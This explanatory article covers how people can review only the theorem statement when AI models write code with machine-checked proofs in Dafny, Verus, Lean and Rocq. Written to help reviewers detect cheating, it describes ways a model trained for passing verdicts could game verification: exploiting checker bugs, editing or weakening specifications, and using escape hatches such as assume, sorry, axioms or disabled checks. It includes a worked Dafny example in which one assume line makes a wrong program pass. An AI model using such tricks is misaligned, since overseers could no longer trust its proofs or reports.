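# Reviewing only the theorem statement when AI writes code with machine-checked proofs

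## What gets proved, what checks it and what a person still reads

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise written description requires. A test tries the program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input the description allows. The description and the proof are both written in a formal language, so another program, called a proof checker, can accept or reject the proof without human help. The technique is decades old, but for most of that time few projects used it because the proofs took specialists so long to write.

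Language models can now write a program together with a proof about it, and the checker can confirm the proof without anyone reading it. Philipp (2026) gives the motive in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*: coding agents produce code faster than people can review it, and if a machine checks the code against its description, people need to review only the description. What that review involves depends partly on the tool. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs of any kind, including proofs about code. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs.

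### The largest element of a list

A verified program has three parts. The statement, or specification, is the formal text that defines what the program must do. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is any further text the checker needs to accept that the implementation meets the statement. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) count the function's signature and every helper definition as part of the statement in *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of verified programming tasks for AI models. This is right because changing a definition changes the meaning of every line that uses it.

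A function that returns the largest element of a nonempty list is small enough to show all three parts at once. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a file from Dafny's own test suite, contains nearly this program:

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires s != []
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |s|
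    invariant m in s
    invariant forall j | 0 <= j < k :: s[j] <= m
  {
    if s[k] > m { m := s[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The top line is the signature, with a sequence of integers `s` as input and an integer `m` as output. The `requires` line is the precondition, a condition on the input, here that `s` is not empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, a condition on the output. The first is that `m` occurs in `s`, and the second, which ends the statement, is that for every position `i` from 0 up to but not including the length `|s|`, the element there is at most `m`.

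The implementation starts with the first element and goes through the sequence, replacing `m` whenever it finds a larger one. The three `invariant` lines are the proof. A loop invariant is a claim that holds when the loop begins and after every pass. Here the claims are that `k` stays within bounds, `m` is always an element of `s`, and `m` is at least as large as every element visited so far. The invariants have no effect when the program runs.

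Stripped of syntax, the statement has the form

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the function, $P$ the precondition and $Q$ the postcondition. In the example $P(x)$ is "$x$ is not empty" and $Q(x, y)$ is "$y$ is in $x$, and no element of $x$ exceeds $y$". The arrow matters. For an input that fails $P$, the formula is true whatever $f$ does, so the proof is silent about `Largest` on an empty sequence. The formula also takes for granted that $f$ returns at all. Dafny checks this separately, by looking for a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot shrink for ever (here `|s| - k`).

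Other code relies on a function's statement much as a human reviewer does. Verus verifies each function separately, and a caller can rely on another function's postcondition but not on its body. Verus's guide shows this with a function `octuple`, which multiplies an 8-bit number by eight. Verus at first rejects the function because an input such as 100 would overflow eight bits, and accepts it once a precondition keeps the input between −16 and 15. A caller's assertion that `octuple(10) == 80` still fails, although the function does return 80, until the programmer adds the postcondition that the result is eight times the input.

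In Lean the precondition can become an argument of the function. Green (2025), in *maximum of a list known to be nonempty*, asked on the Lean community's chat how to take a maximum without handling the empty case. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa answered with a function that takes two things, a list `l` and a proof `h` that `l` is not empty. Another participant, Kenny Lau, disliked the idea, since every caller then has to carry such a proof around. Lean's core library now has a function of this kind all the same, `List.max`, and with it the example is short:

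```lean
def largest (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) : Int := l.max h

theorem largest_correct (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    largest l h ∈ l ∧ ∀ b ∈ l, b ≤ largest l h :=
  ⟨List.max_mem h, fun _ hb => List.le_max_of_mem hb⟩
```

The `def` line is the implementation. `largest` requires a proof `h` that its list is nonempty, so nobody can call it on an empty list. The theorem's name and the text up to `:=` are the statement, which means that for every list `l` and every proof `h` that `l` is nonempty, the result is in `l` and (`∧`) every `b` in `l` is at most the result. The last line is the proof, which combines two lemmas from Lean's *Init.Data.List.MinMax*, one for each clause.

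Those lemmas apply to lists of many types, not only integers, so they require the type to have a linear order and a `max` that agrees with it. An older copy of the file, LeanSearch's *Init.Data.List.MinMax*, states these conditions as hypotheses, such as that `max a b` always equals `a` or `b`. Integers meet the conditions, but standard floating-point numbers do not, because the special value "not a number" is not less than or equal to itself. In a general theorem, such conditions are part of $P$, just as "the list is not empty" is, but they are easier to miss.

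### Two kinds of checker

Lean and Rocq turn every proof into a proof term and check that term. The last line of the Lean example is already almost such a term. In these systems a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "for every `b` in `l`, …" is a function that takes any `b`, with evidence that `b` is in `l`, and returns a proof of the rest. A small program called the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. If someone swapped the two lemmas in the example's pair, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the theorem.

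People and models usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and assemble the proof term. Rocq's manual describes the division between tactics and kernel as the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that the code users have to trust should be small and well delimited, however complicated the rest becomes. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, users still have to trust that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it properly, and that the hardware and operating system don't corrupt the result. Anyone who runs the compiled program also has to trust the compiler.

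Even a small kernel can be thousands of lines long and contain critical bugs. *McTT* (Jang, Gaulin and colleagues, 2025) puts Rocq's kernel at about 41,000 lines of code and Lean's at about 8,000, and reports that Rocq has had on average one critical bug a year. Lean's kernel has had critical bugs too. One, fixed on July 28, 2026, let a malicious piece of proof-building code get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows (Lean release notes, 2026). The main defence is to use independently written kernels, because a flaw in one is unlikely to recur in another. A slide presentation by Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, which did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, also showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated flaw in nanoda, so agreement between two kernels is strong evidence that a proof is correct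 but doesn't guarantee it.

Dafny and Verus instead rely on an SMT solver, which is an automatic logic solver. According to Dafny's user guide, the tool translates the program into verification conditions, logical formulas that must all be true if the program meets its statement, and passes them to the solver, typically Z3. For `Largest`, the formulas include the following: the sequence has a first element, so `s[0]` is legal (Dafny uses the precondition here); the invariants hold when the loop starts; if they hold before a pass, they hold after it; and when the loop stops, they imply the postcondition. The last formula is easy to check by hand. The loop stops only when `k` is no longer below `|s|`, and the first invariant keeps `k` from exceeding `|s|`, so the two are equal and the third invariant covers the whole sequence.

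The solver gets the negation of each formula and looks for values that make the original formula false. If it answers "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and the tool counts the formula as proved. As Philipp points out, Verus itself checks no proof at this stage. Anyone could check a counterexample by plugging in the numbers, but "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect. Trusting that answer therefore means trusting the whole solver and the translation that produced the formulas.

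Both have had errors. *Once4All* (2025), which tests solvers on many generated inputs, found four soundness bugs in Z3 and another solver, cvc5. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) note in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct and that both have had soundness bugs. They built versions of the two that are proved correct for a subset of the language.

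How much verifier bugs matter in practice is open to dispute. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes a strong case for treating verifiers as critical software, but its author writes in a footnote of being "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. That doubt is reasonable when a person writes the proof in good faith, since an honest mistake would have to trigger the bug by chance. It is weaker when the proof comes from a model whose training rewards a passing verdict, because, as Philipp argues, that training gives the model a strong incentive to find the bugs. Philipp's remedy is to make Z3 write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" result and have separately verified checkers examine it. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, so for those packages the solver no longer has to be trusted, though most of Verus's translation still does.

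In return, Dafny and Verus provide automation. The solver worked out every step between the invariants and the postcondition of `Largest` by itself, whereas in Lean a person or a tactic has to construct each step.

### Why an untrusted author can write the proof

Neither procedure depends on who wrote the proof. Suppose a model submits a version of `Largest` whose body is the single assignment `m := s[0]`. The first clause of the postcondition holds, but the second is false for the list [1, 2] and so can't be proved. A sound checker will reject any attempted proof, however long or plausible.

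Verifiers sometimes reject correct programs. If a model writes the right loop but leaves out the invariant `m in s`, Dafny rejects the program, even though the invariant doesn't affect how it runs. This is because after a loop, the verifier can use only what the invariants establish about the variables that changed. A solver can also return "unknown" or never finish, since no procedure settles every formula of this kind. These failures require another attempt but don't let a wrong program through.

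This reasoning is older than language models. Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* explains that even a buggy tactic cannot bring an incorrect proof into the system, because the kernel does the final check. For this purpose, a language model is another unreliable tactic. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann and Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3 and Lean, have each argued for dividing the work this way.

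A model can still avoid proving a claim by using an escape hatch, a documented feature that makes the checker accept the claim without proof. All four languages have them, such as `assume` in Verus. A model that can edit the theorem statement can also replace it with a different one and prove that. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. This classification is about how carefully to check the proofs and isn't evidence that any model intends to mislead.

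### A valid proof of what?

Lean's manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can check the proof, but neither it nor the other three tools can establish that the statement is the one somebody intended. Without the clause `ensures m in s`, for example, the Dafny program's specification would allow a function that adds up the absolute values of all the elements, because that sum is at least as large as any of them. The function would return 8 for the list [3, 5], and the proof that it meets its specification would still be valid.

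Proof can help a little with the second question. Debian's file includes a lemma, `MaximumIsUnique`, that any two numbers satisfying both clauses for the same sequence are equal, and Lean's library has a counterpart, `max_eq_iff`. So the two clauses leave exactly one possible answer for each nonempty list. No lemma can settle whether the largest value was the right thing to ask for, rather than, say, its position in the list. The comment at the top of the Dafny file describes the function as "fully specified by two preconditions", though they are postconditions. Dafny verifies the file anyway, because it doesn't check comments.

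A person who means to leave the code and the proof unread has this work to do, in order:

1. Fix the statement before the model starts.
2. Look for claims that the model assumed instead of proving.
3. Recheck the proof against the statement as fixed.
4. Read the statement, with every definition it uses.
5. Test the statement.
6. Look at what surrounds the proved code, such as the compiler and any unproved parts.

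## Fixing the statement and leaving code and proof to the model

Everything later in the review depends on the statement staying put, since a model that can edit it can prove something easier instead.

### From a property to a finished proof

The reviewer starts by choosing a property and writing it down with every definition it needs. For the largest element of a list, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use a Lean specification that makes a task file like this:

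```lean
def Spec (xs : List Int) (m : Int) : Prop :=
  m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m

def listMax (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int := sorry

theorem listMax_spec (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    Spec xs (listMax xs h) := by sorry
```

`Spec` names the two clauses from the earlier example. The first `sorry` stands in for the code and the second for a proof, and Lean accepts the unfinished file with a warning. This file is the challenge, and the file the model returns is the solution. In Dafny, the reviewer writes the signature with its `requires` and `ensures` lines and puts a placeholder where the body will go.

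The definitions need as much protection as the theorem. If a model redefines `Spec xs m` as `True`, the theorem's text doesn't change, but its proof takes only one word. P³'s prompt tells the model never to modify specifications, but a model may not follow it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a stronger method, called a contract lock. The tool records the approved contract and every definition it depends on, including those in libraries, and accepts a change only after the user confirms it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract the specification from each submission and require it to match the original exactly.

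The model then works in a loop. In Ma and colleagues' version, it has up to 20 turns, and on each turn it can run the verifier, run the program on an input, audit its own work for cheating, or submit. The verifier reports which obligations failed, what kind they are, and where they are. For example, if the model left out the invariant `m in s` in the Dafny program, the error would point to the first `ensures` line.

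Proof attempts take a lot of effort, so it helps to catch false claims before trying to prove them. Wesselink and colleagues' agent first writes a Python version of the program and checks the postconditions on random inputs. It then tests each proposed loop invariant on real runs. Using this workflow with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the group verified 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs, many within hours or a few days.

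The loop ends when the checker accepts the solution or the budget runs out. Li and colleagues allowed $30 and three hours per task. Running out of budget is weak evidence about the program. Of the 48 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed with P³ on one benchmark, 26 ended in a timeout or a tool failure.

Sometimes the statement is at fault. Suppose the reviewer forgot the precondition that the list is not empty. No program can return an element of an empty list, so the model would use up its budget on an impossible task. The fix is to unlock the statement and add `s != []`. A person needs to do this, because a model free to change the statement might add `|s| == 1` instead, which would make returning the first element provably correct.

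### Contracts, reference programs, round trips and invariants

The running example is a contract, meaning a precondition and a postcondition. Contracts suit functions whose answer is easier to describe than to compute. They usually don't specify the algorithm, running time or memory use, so a linear search satisfies the same contract as a binary search.

It is also easy to forget a clause. Butcher, in *Lean-ing into Software Engineering*, describes a function that splits a list before every element that passes some test. With the test "equals 0", the list [1, 2, 0, 3] becomes [[1, 2], [0, 3]]. Butcher states four properties:

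- joining the groups gives back the original list
- no group is empty
- no element after the first in a group passes the test
- every group except the first starts with an element that passes

Together they allow only one result for each list. A function that added an empty group to the end of every result would satisfy three of them but not the second. Claude Code wrote the proofs, which take about 160 lines.

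Butcher's article also includes theorems stating that a new program is equivalent to a reference program. The first implementation can exhaust the stack on long lists, so Butcher had Claude Code write others and prove that each returns exactly what the first does. That statement is one line long, whatever the new code looks like. Equivalence is the natural choice for an optimisation or a replacement, but the new program inherits any mistake in the reference. That can be desirable when users depend on the existing behaviour. For this reason, Amazon Web Services (AWS) spent four years rebuilding its authorization engine in Dafny to behave like the old one. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that the team compared it with 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production before deployment. Those comparisons were tests, so they are strong evidence of equivalence but not a proof.

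A round-trip law requires that undoing an operation gives back the original data. The main theorem of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, is a law of this kind, stating that decompressing what the library compressed returns the input. Such laws are short and don't require a description of the file format, but leaving out the format also makes them weak. Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy the law without compressing anything. The law also doesn't cover how the decompressor behaves on files the library didn't compress.

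Round-trip laws can also require too much. Li and colleagues print a Lean task based on Fabric, a Python library whose settings have levels of precedence. One theorem requires that after a program sets a key to a value at any level, looking up the key returns that value. This must hold even when the key already has a value at a higher level, so a low-priority setting must override a high-priority one, which defeats the purpose of precedence. A second theorem, meant to enforce precedence, follows directly from the first and so adds no further requirement.

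Operating systems and other programs that run indefinitely have no single output to describe, so theorems about them usually state invariants, properties that hold throughout every execution. Invariants typically rule out bad events without requiring the program to do anything useful, and they don't cover secrecy unless someone states it separately. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code and Rocq to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. One of their theorems says that if a user types `echo hello world` at the console, the system can print only `hello world` or one of several listed errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran xv6 in an emulator to check that it does print. Their theorems also don't rule out one process leaking data to another.

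### Dafny, Verus, Lean or Rocq

Dafny and Verus need the least proof text. *MiniF2F Dafny* reports that Dafny verified 99 of 244 competition mathematics problems with no proof text at all. Cedar, AWS's language for access policies, allows a rough comparison on real software because its developers moved their proofs from Dafny to Lean. The main theorem is that if Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating the policy never causes a type error. The Dafny proof was about 2,000 lines long, according to Cedar's documentation, and the Lean proof was 4,686, according to a later figure from AWS. Butcher estimates 10 to 20 lines of Lean proof per line of code. The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of source code, but it reasons about individual processor steps. Since nobody reads these proofs, longer ones mainly require more computing time and money rather than more human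 attention.

The best comparison of feedback across languages comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave models the same 77 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash soon stopped making syntax errors and could work on the logic. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, probably because it had to satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean it often cited lemmas that don't exist.

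Lean still gives useful feedback. It can display exactly what remains to be proved at each step, while Dafny reports which claim failed but not which fact the solver was missing. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) gives the example of Dafny failing to prove that one set is smaller than another that contains it until someone adds an assertion about their difference. But a model benefits from Lean's display only if its tools pass on that information. The set-up in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) did so only five times per task, which may explain part of Lean's low score there. Neither comparison included Rocq, but it shows remaining goals much as Lean does, so I expect it to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

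Proofs that rely on a solver can break for reasons unrelated to their logic. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of the assertions in solver queries, which doesn't change what the queries mean. Z3's behaviour was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen queries from one kind of program checker and on 29% of the hard ones. Those queries didn't come from Dafny or Verus, but Wesselink and colleagues found the same problem in Dafny, where a file could fail when checked as a whole even though every obligation in it had passed separately.

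Changing the solver is riskier still. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested other solvers on queries from projects already verified with Z3. With a minute per query, cvc5 solved 95.3% of a set from Verus, so a project that switched would have to repair about one query in twenty. A finished Lean or Rocq proof term doesn't depend on a solver's search, although the tactics that produced it can stop working when a library changes. In all four languages, new code usually needs a new proof.

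The languages also differ in what code runs. Verus programs are Rust programs, and compilation removes their specifications and proofs. Dafny translates to languages such as Python, Java and C++, and AWS runs its authorization engine as Java. Lean compiles to native code, and *A complete production webapp in Lean* (Butcher, 2026) describes a whole web application written in it. However, Lean has few libraries for everyday software. Cedar's production code is in Rust, while its proofs are about a Lean model roughly a tenth of the size. Lean's account of the project describes millions of random tests that compare the two. Rocq users usually translate their programs to a language such as OCaml. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided translation by proving their theorem about the compiled kernel's bytes, so they don't have to trust the C compiler.

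Dafny is therefore the easiest place to start for a self-contained algorithm, and Verus makes sense for a product that must be in Rust. Lean and Rocq require more work from the model, but the reviewer has to trust less software.

### AxDafny: checks around a verifier

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built their agent around a proposer, a language model that writes a complete Dafny file. Each file then goes through these checks:

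1. A program confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still there.
2. A text filter rejects known escape hatches such as `assume`.
3. Dafny tries to verify the file.
4. A second language model looks for tricks that the earlier checks miss, such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true.

If any check fails, the proposer tries again, up to 20 times. Each time, it gets the reasons for the failure, its previous attempt in full, and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts.

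The clause check allows new clauses because helper lemmas need their own, so it would miss a new precondition on the main method, which would weaken the statement while leaving every original clause in place. Inside the loop, only the second model could catch this. An exact comparison of the main method's clauses, like the one Ma and colleagues use, would catch it without relying on a model's judgement.

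On 250 competition problems with given specifications, AxDafny verified 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny had 20 attempts, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of its design. Zhao and colleagues found that an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did no better by repairing its work than by making the same number of fresh attempts, whereas Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny score over 15 rounds of repair. Feedback probably accounts for much of AxDafny's gain, but measuring how much would require a baseline of 20 separate attempts.

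Breen and colleagues also ran the verified programs on the contests' original tests. Of AxDafny's 75 verified solutions to easy problems, only 32 passed. Another 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The failures were due partly to Dafny's translation to Python and partly to the specifications, which set no limit on running time and so gave the agent no reason to look for a fast program. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) similarly concludes, from building verified security software, that an agent can achieve only what it receives feedback on.

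### P³: planning the proof before the code

AxDafny's loop leaves the proposer to choose an implementation and then discover how hard it is to verify. Li and colleagues designed P³ to consider the proof first. They illustrate the reason with two programs for the task at the start of this section:

```lean
def listMaxA : (xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → Int
  | [a], _ => a
  | a :: b :: rs, _ => max a (listMaxA (b :: rs) (by simp))

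def listMaxB (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max xs.head!
```

Version A returns the only element of a one-element list. For a longer list, it returns the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest. Version B goes through the list from left to right, keeping a running maximum that starts as the first element. Both return 5 for [3, 5, 2].

The proof for A is a direct induction whose step needs only that `Spec` holds for the rest of the list. In that case, the recursive call returns some $r$ that is in the rest and at least as large as everything there. Then $\max(a, r)$ is either $a$ or $r$, so it is in the full list. It is also at least as large as both, so nothing in the list exceeds it.

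The same induction fails for B. After B has processed the 3 in [3, 5, 2], it must still process [5, 2] with a running maximum of 3, but the assumption about [5, 2] concerns a run that starts with 5. The proof needs a more general lemma: for any starting value $i$ and any list $ys$, the result is either $i$ or an element of $ys$, and is at least as large as all of them. Setting $i$ to the first element then gives the theorem. This lemma plays the same role as the loop invariants in the Dafny version, and `Spec` contains no hint of it. The full proof takes roughly 20 lines for A and 35 for B.

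A is easier to prove correct, but that doesn't make it the better program. Unlike B, it can exhaust the stack on a very long list, because it has to finish each recursive call before it can take a maximum. The library function `List.max` is a third option, and its existing lemmas made the proof a single line in the earlier example.

P³ makes the model weigh such options in a written plan before it edits the Lean file. The plan restates the specification and any instruction about the algorithm, describes how the program divides up the problem, names the library functions and lemmas it will use, and sketches the proof, including every extra lemma it needs. Once the plan passes a separate check, the model writes the full code with `sorry` in place of the proofs, then fills in the proofs using Lean's error messages. It fixes small errors directly. If the same error survives two rounds, or the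 proof needs a lemma that the plan didn't name, the model discards the plan and makes a new one.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved. Verina contains 189 short programming tasks, AlgoVeri, by Zhao and colleagues, contains 77 tasks, and Lean4Commit0 contains 108 tasks based on real software libraries.

| Method | Verina | AlgoVeri | Lean4Commit0 |
|---|---|---|---|
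| Lean tools, no set strategy | 68.8 | 39.0 | 13.9 |
| Program first, then proof | 68.3 | 40.3 | 17.6 |
| Plan for the program only | 69.8 | 44.8 | 13.9 |
| P³ | 74.6 | 48.1 | 22.2 |

The third row matters most because it separates the benefit of planning the proof from the benefit of planning in general. On AlgoVeri, P³ and that row differ by only two or three tasks, and the researchers ran each task once, so chance could explain the difference. P³'s advantage over the first two methods is more convincing because it appeared with all four models on all three benchmarks.

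### Who drafts the statement

A person who writes the statement has to know the formal language well enough to say what they mean in it, but writing it makes them decide each detail themselves, such as whether an empty list is allowed. Alternatively, a model can draft the statement and a person can confirm it. In Wesselink and colleagues' workflow, the model turns a published algorithm into pseudocode, lists the ambiguities it found, proposes how to settle them, and then writes the contract. The person reviews all of this before the model writes any code. This order matters because a reviewer who already has working code may be tempted to accept whatever contract it satisfies.

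Reviewing a drafted specification takes less skill in writing formal language than drafting one, but more suspicion, because the most likely error is an omission. Models helped draft the 250 specifications for AxDafny's benchmark, and a later review found that 14 needed correction. One of them represented a choice of objects as a sequence without forbidding repeats, so a program could have picked the same object twice. Every line of that draft could look right to a reader. Before opening a draft, it helps to list in ordinary language what the program must do and must never do, and then to look for each item in the draft.

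The danger grows when one model writes both the statement and the code. If it misunderstands the request, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will confirm that they agree. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), which goes furthest in this direction, agents choose the properties, write the specifications and prove them with almost no human involvement. Across three codebases, they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The method is useful for finding bugs, but a theorem that no person has read gives no assurance that the software does what people wanted.

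## Finding claims that were assumed instead of proved

Dafny rejects the version of `Largest` whose body is only `m := s[0]`, but one extra line makes Dafny accept it:

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires s != []
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  assume {:axiom} forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] <= m;
}
```

The statement hasn't changed. `assume` makes the verifier treat a claim as true from that line on, and here the claim is the clause that the program fails to meet. The line has no effect at run time, so the program still returns 3 for the list [3, 5].

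A proof that uses assumed claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$ establishes only

$$(A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow \big(\text{for every input } x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))\big).$$

If any of the claims is false, this formula is true for every program $f$, including incorrect ones. A reviewer who reads only the theorem statement sees just the part in the large brackets, so they also need a list of the claims to its left. Lean and Rocq can produce that list for a particular theorem, because a proof term names every lemma and axiom it uses. Dafny and Verus rely on a solver, whose "unsatisfiable" result doesn't include such a record, so the reviewer has to look for assumptions in the program itself.

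### Lean

`sorry`, the placeholder in the challenge file, lets people put off a proof while they work on the rest of a file. `axiom` declares a named claim without proof. Its legitimate uses include describing a function that Lean can't inspect, such as one written in C. Internally, Lean turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`.

An unproved claim is easy to overlook when it is in a lemma and not in the main theorem:

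```lean
theorem head_is_max (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    ∀ b ∈ l, b ≤ l.head h := by sorry

def largest (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) : Int := l.head h

theorem largest_correct (l : List Int) (h : l ≠ []) :
    largest l h ∈ l ∧ ∀ b ∈ l, b ≤ largest l h :=
  ⟨List.head_mem h, head_is_max l h⟩
```

This `largest` returns the first element, and the lemma `head_is_max` is false. Lean prints a warning at the lemma, yet the editor shows two blue check marks beside `largest_correct`. According to Lean's manual, the marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel had already accepted `head_is_max` because its proof uses the axiom `sorryAx`. To check `largest_correct`, the kernel uses the lemma's statement without rechecking its proof. The marks therefore confirm only the last step. If the model puts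 the lemma in another file, the warning appears with that file instead.

The command `#print axioms largest_correct` lists the axioms that the proof of `largest_correct` uses, directly or through other theorems.

| What the command lists | What it means |
|---|---|
| nothing, or only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` | the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's logic |
| `sorryAx` | the theorem, or something it depends on, is unfinished |
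| a name containing `_native` | Lean ran compiled code and took the answer on trust |
| any other name | somebody declared an axiom, and the theorem depends on it |

The three names in the top row are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one. `Quot.sound`, which is used for grouping elements into classes, puts related elements in the same class. Ordinary proofs come to depend on these axioms without their authors noticing. Project Navi's *Axiom Dashboard* reports the result of running the command on all 42 declarations of a Lean project about dynamical systems, and each declaration depends on exactly these three axioms.

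Some proofs come down to a long calculation, which the kernel can do, but slowly. With native evaluation, Lean compiles and runs the calculation, and the kernel accepts the answer. The tactic `decide` does this when given the option `+native`, and so does `bv_decide`, a tactic for arithmetic on fixed-width binary numbers. The reviewer then has to trust Lean's compiler and every place where a library gives the compiler different code from the definition the kernel uses.

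A mismatch between a definition and its compiled code is enough to prove anything. Suppose a constant is defined as 0, but the `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler use code that returns 1. Native evaluation proves that the constant equals 1, the kernel can prove that it equals 0, and any statement follows from the contradiction.

Up to Lean 4.28, the axiom list showed every use of native evaluation as the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a reader could tell only that the proof relied on compiled code somewhere. Since 4.29, `decide +native` and `bv_decide` have added a separate axiom for each computation, and version 4.35 removed the older mechanism. An old checking script that rejects only `sorryAx` and `Lean.trustCompiler` will therefore accept a native proof today. A script that permits only the three standard axioms rejects native proofs both before and after the change.

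According to Lean's manual, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`. When a model wrote the proof, rejecting native evaluation altogether is simpler, because the model could also have written compiled code that doesn't match its logical definition. Kernels other than Lean's own also can't repeat the computation without Lean's compiler.

Even a clean list isn't conclusive when the author is untrusted, because a Lean file can run code that adds a theorem without the kernel checking it. Catching this requires rechecking the proof somewhere the model can't tamper with it, which is the next step of the review.

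### Rocq

In Rocq, `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and keeps its statement for later use. `Axiom` and `Parameter` both declare something without proof or definition. By convention, people use `Axiom` for claims and `Parameter` for objects, such as a function that other software will supply.

A Rocq file can also switch off some of the checks that keep the logic consistent, and this is harder to notice because nobody writes down a claim. Boulier (2019), in *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added commands for turning three of them on and off:

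- `Unset Guard Checking` allows recursive functions that may never finish. Such a function can "prove" any claim by calling itself for ever.
- `Unset Positivity Checking` allows data types built from functions that take the same type as input, which can also lead to endless computation.
- `Unset Universe Checking` allows a type of all types to contain itself, a circularity that leads to a paradox.

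People use these commands for experiments, or for functions that do terminate but for a reason the guard check can't detect. The command-line option `-type-in-type` switches off the universe check for a whole run, which makes the logic inconsistent, according to Rocq's manual.

`Print Typing Flags` shows whether the three checks are on at that moment, so it would miss a file that switched a check off for one definition and then on again. `Print Assumptions`, followed by the theorem's name, is more useful. *Vernacular commands*, a chapter of the manual from when Rocq was called Coq, defines the command's output as all the axioms, parameters and variables the theorem depends on. The command also lists definitions that Rocq accepted with a check switched off. For a theorem with no assumptions, it prints "Closed under the global context". Rocq builds in none of Lean's three standard axioms, so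 if a proof uses classical logic, the output will include an axiom for it, and the reviewer has to know the usual ones by name.

A separate program, `rocqchk`, rechecks compiled files, and its `-o` option summarizes the assumptions in those files and their imports, not just those used by one theorem. In a chat exchange between Gilbert and Palmskog (2023), the tool reported an axiom about equality for a file that contained only an import line. An axiom in this summary is therefore a reason to run `Print Assumptions` to check whether the theorem needs it.

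Some options also make these tools check less. `-admit` makes `rocqchk` accept a module and everything it depends on without checking them, and `-norec` makes it skip a module's dependencies. The compiler's `-vos` option skips proofs and, according to the manual, is meant only for development. Reviewers should run the full compilation themselves instead of relying on compiled files from the model.

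### Dafny

Dafny's reference manual describes a longer list of escape hatches.

| Construct | What Dafny takes on trust | Legitimate use | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assume P` | `P`, from that line on | postponing one proof while working on another | a warning |
| `assume {:axiom} P` | the same | a claim that somebody takes responsibility for | no warning |
| `{:axiom}` on a lemma, function or method | its postcondition | a known fact that is costly to prove | no complaint about a missing body |
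| a method, lemma or loop without a body | its contract or invariant | writing the body later | the compiler objects, but the verifier doesn't |
| `{:extern}` | the contract of code written in another language | calling a library | no complaint about a missing body |
| `{:verify false}` | everything in the function or method | almost none, and the manual discourages it | the attribute in the source |
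| `{:only}` | everything else in the same file | concentrating on one proof | always a warning |
| `expect P` | `P`, from that line on | tests and checks on external code | the program halts if `P` is false |

Missing bodies are the easiest to overlook in an automated pipeline. The verifier has nothing to check against the contract, so it reports no error, and only the compiler flags the omission. A pipeline that runs `dafny verify` but never compiles the program would accept a lemma with no proof. Adding `{:axiom}` stops the compiler from flagging it too.

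`expect` is less dangerous than `assume` because the compiled program tests the claim. If the false claim in `Largest` followed `expect` instead of `assume {:axiom}`, the program would stop with an error on [3, 5] rather than return the wrong answer. Dafny would still report the program as verified, even though it gives no answer for that input.

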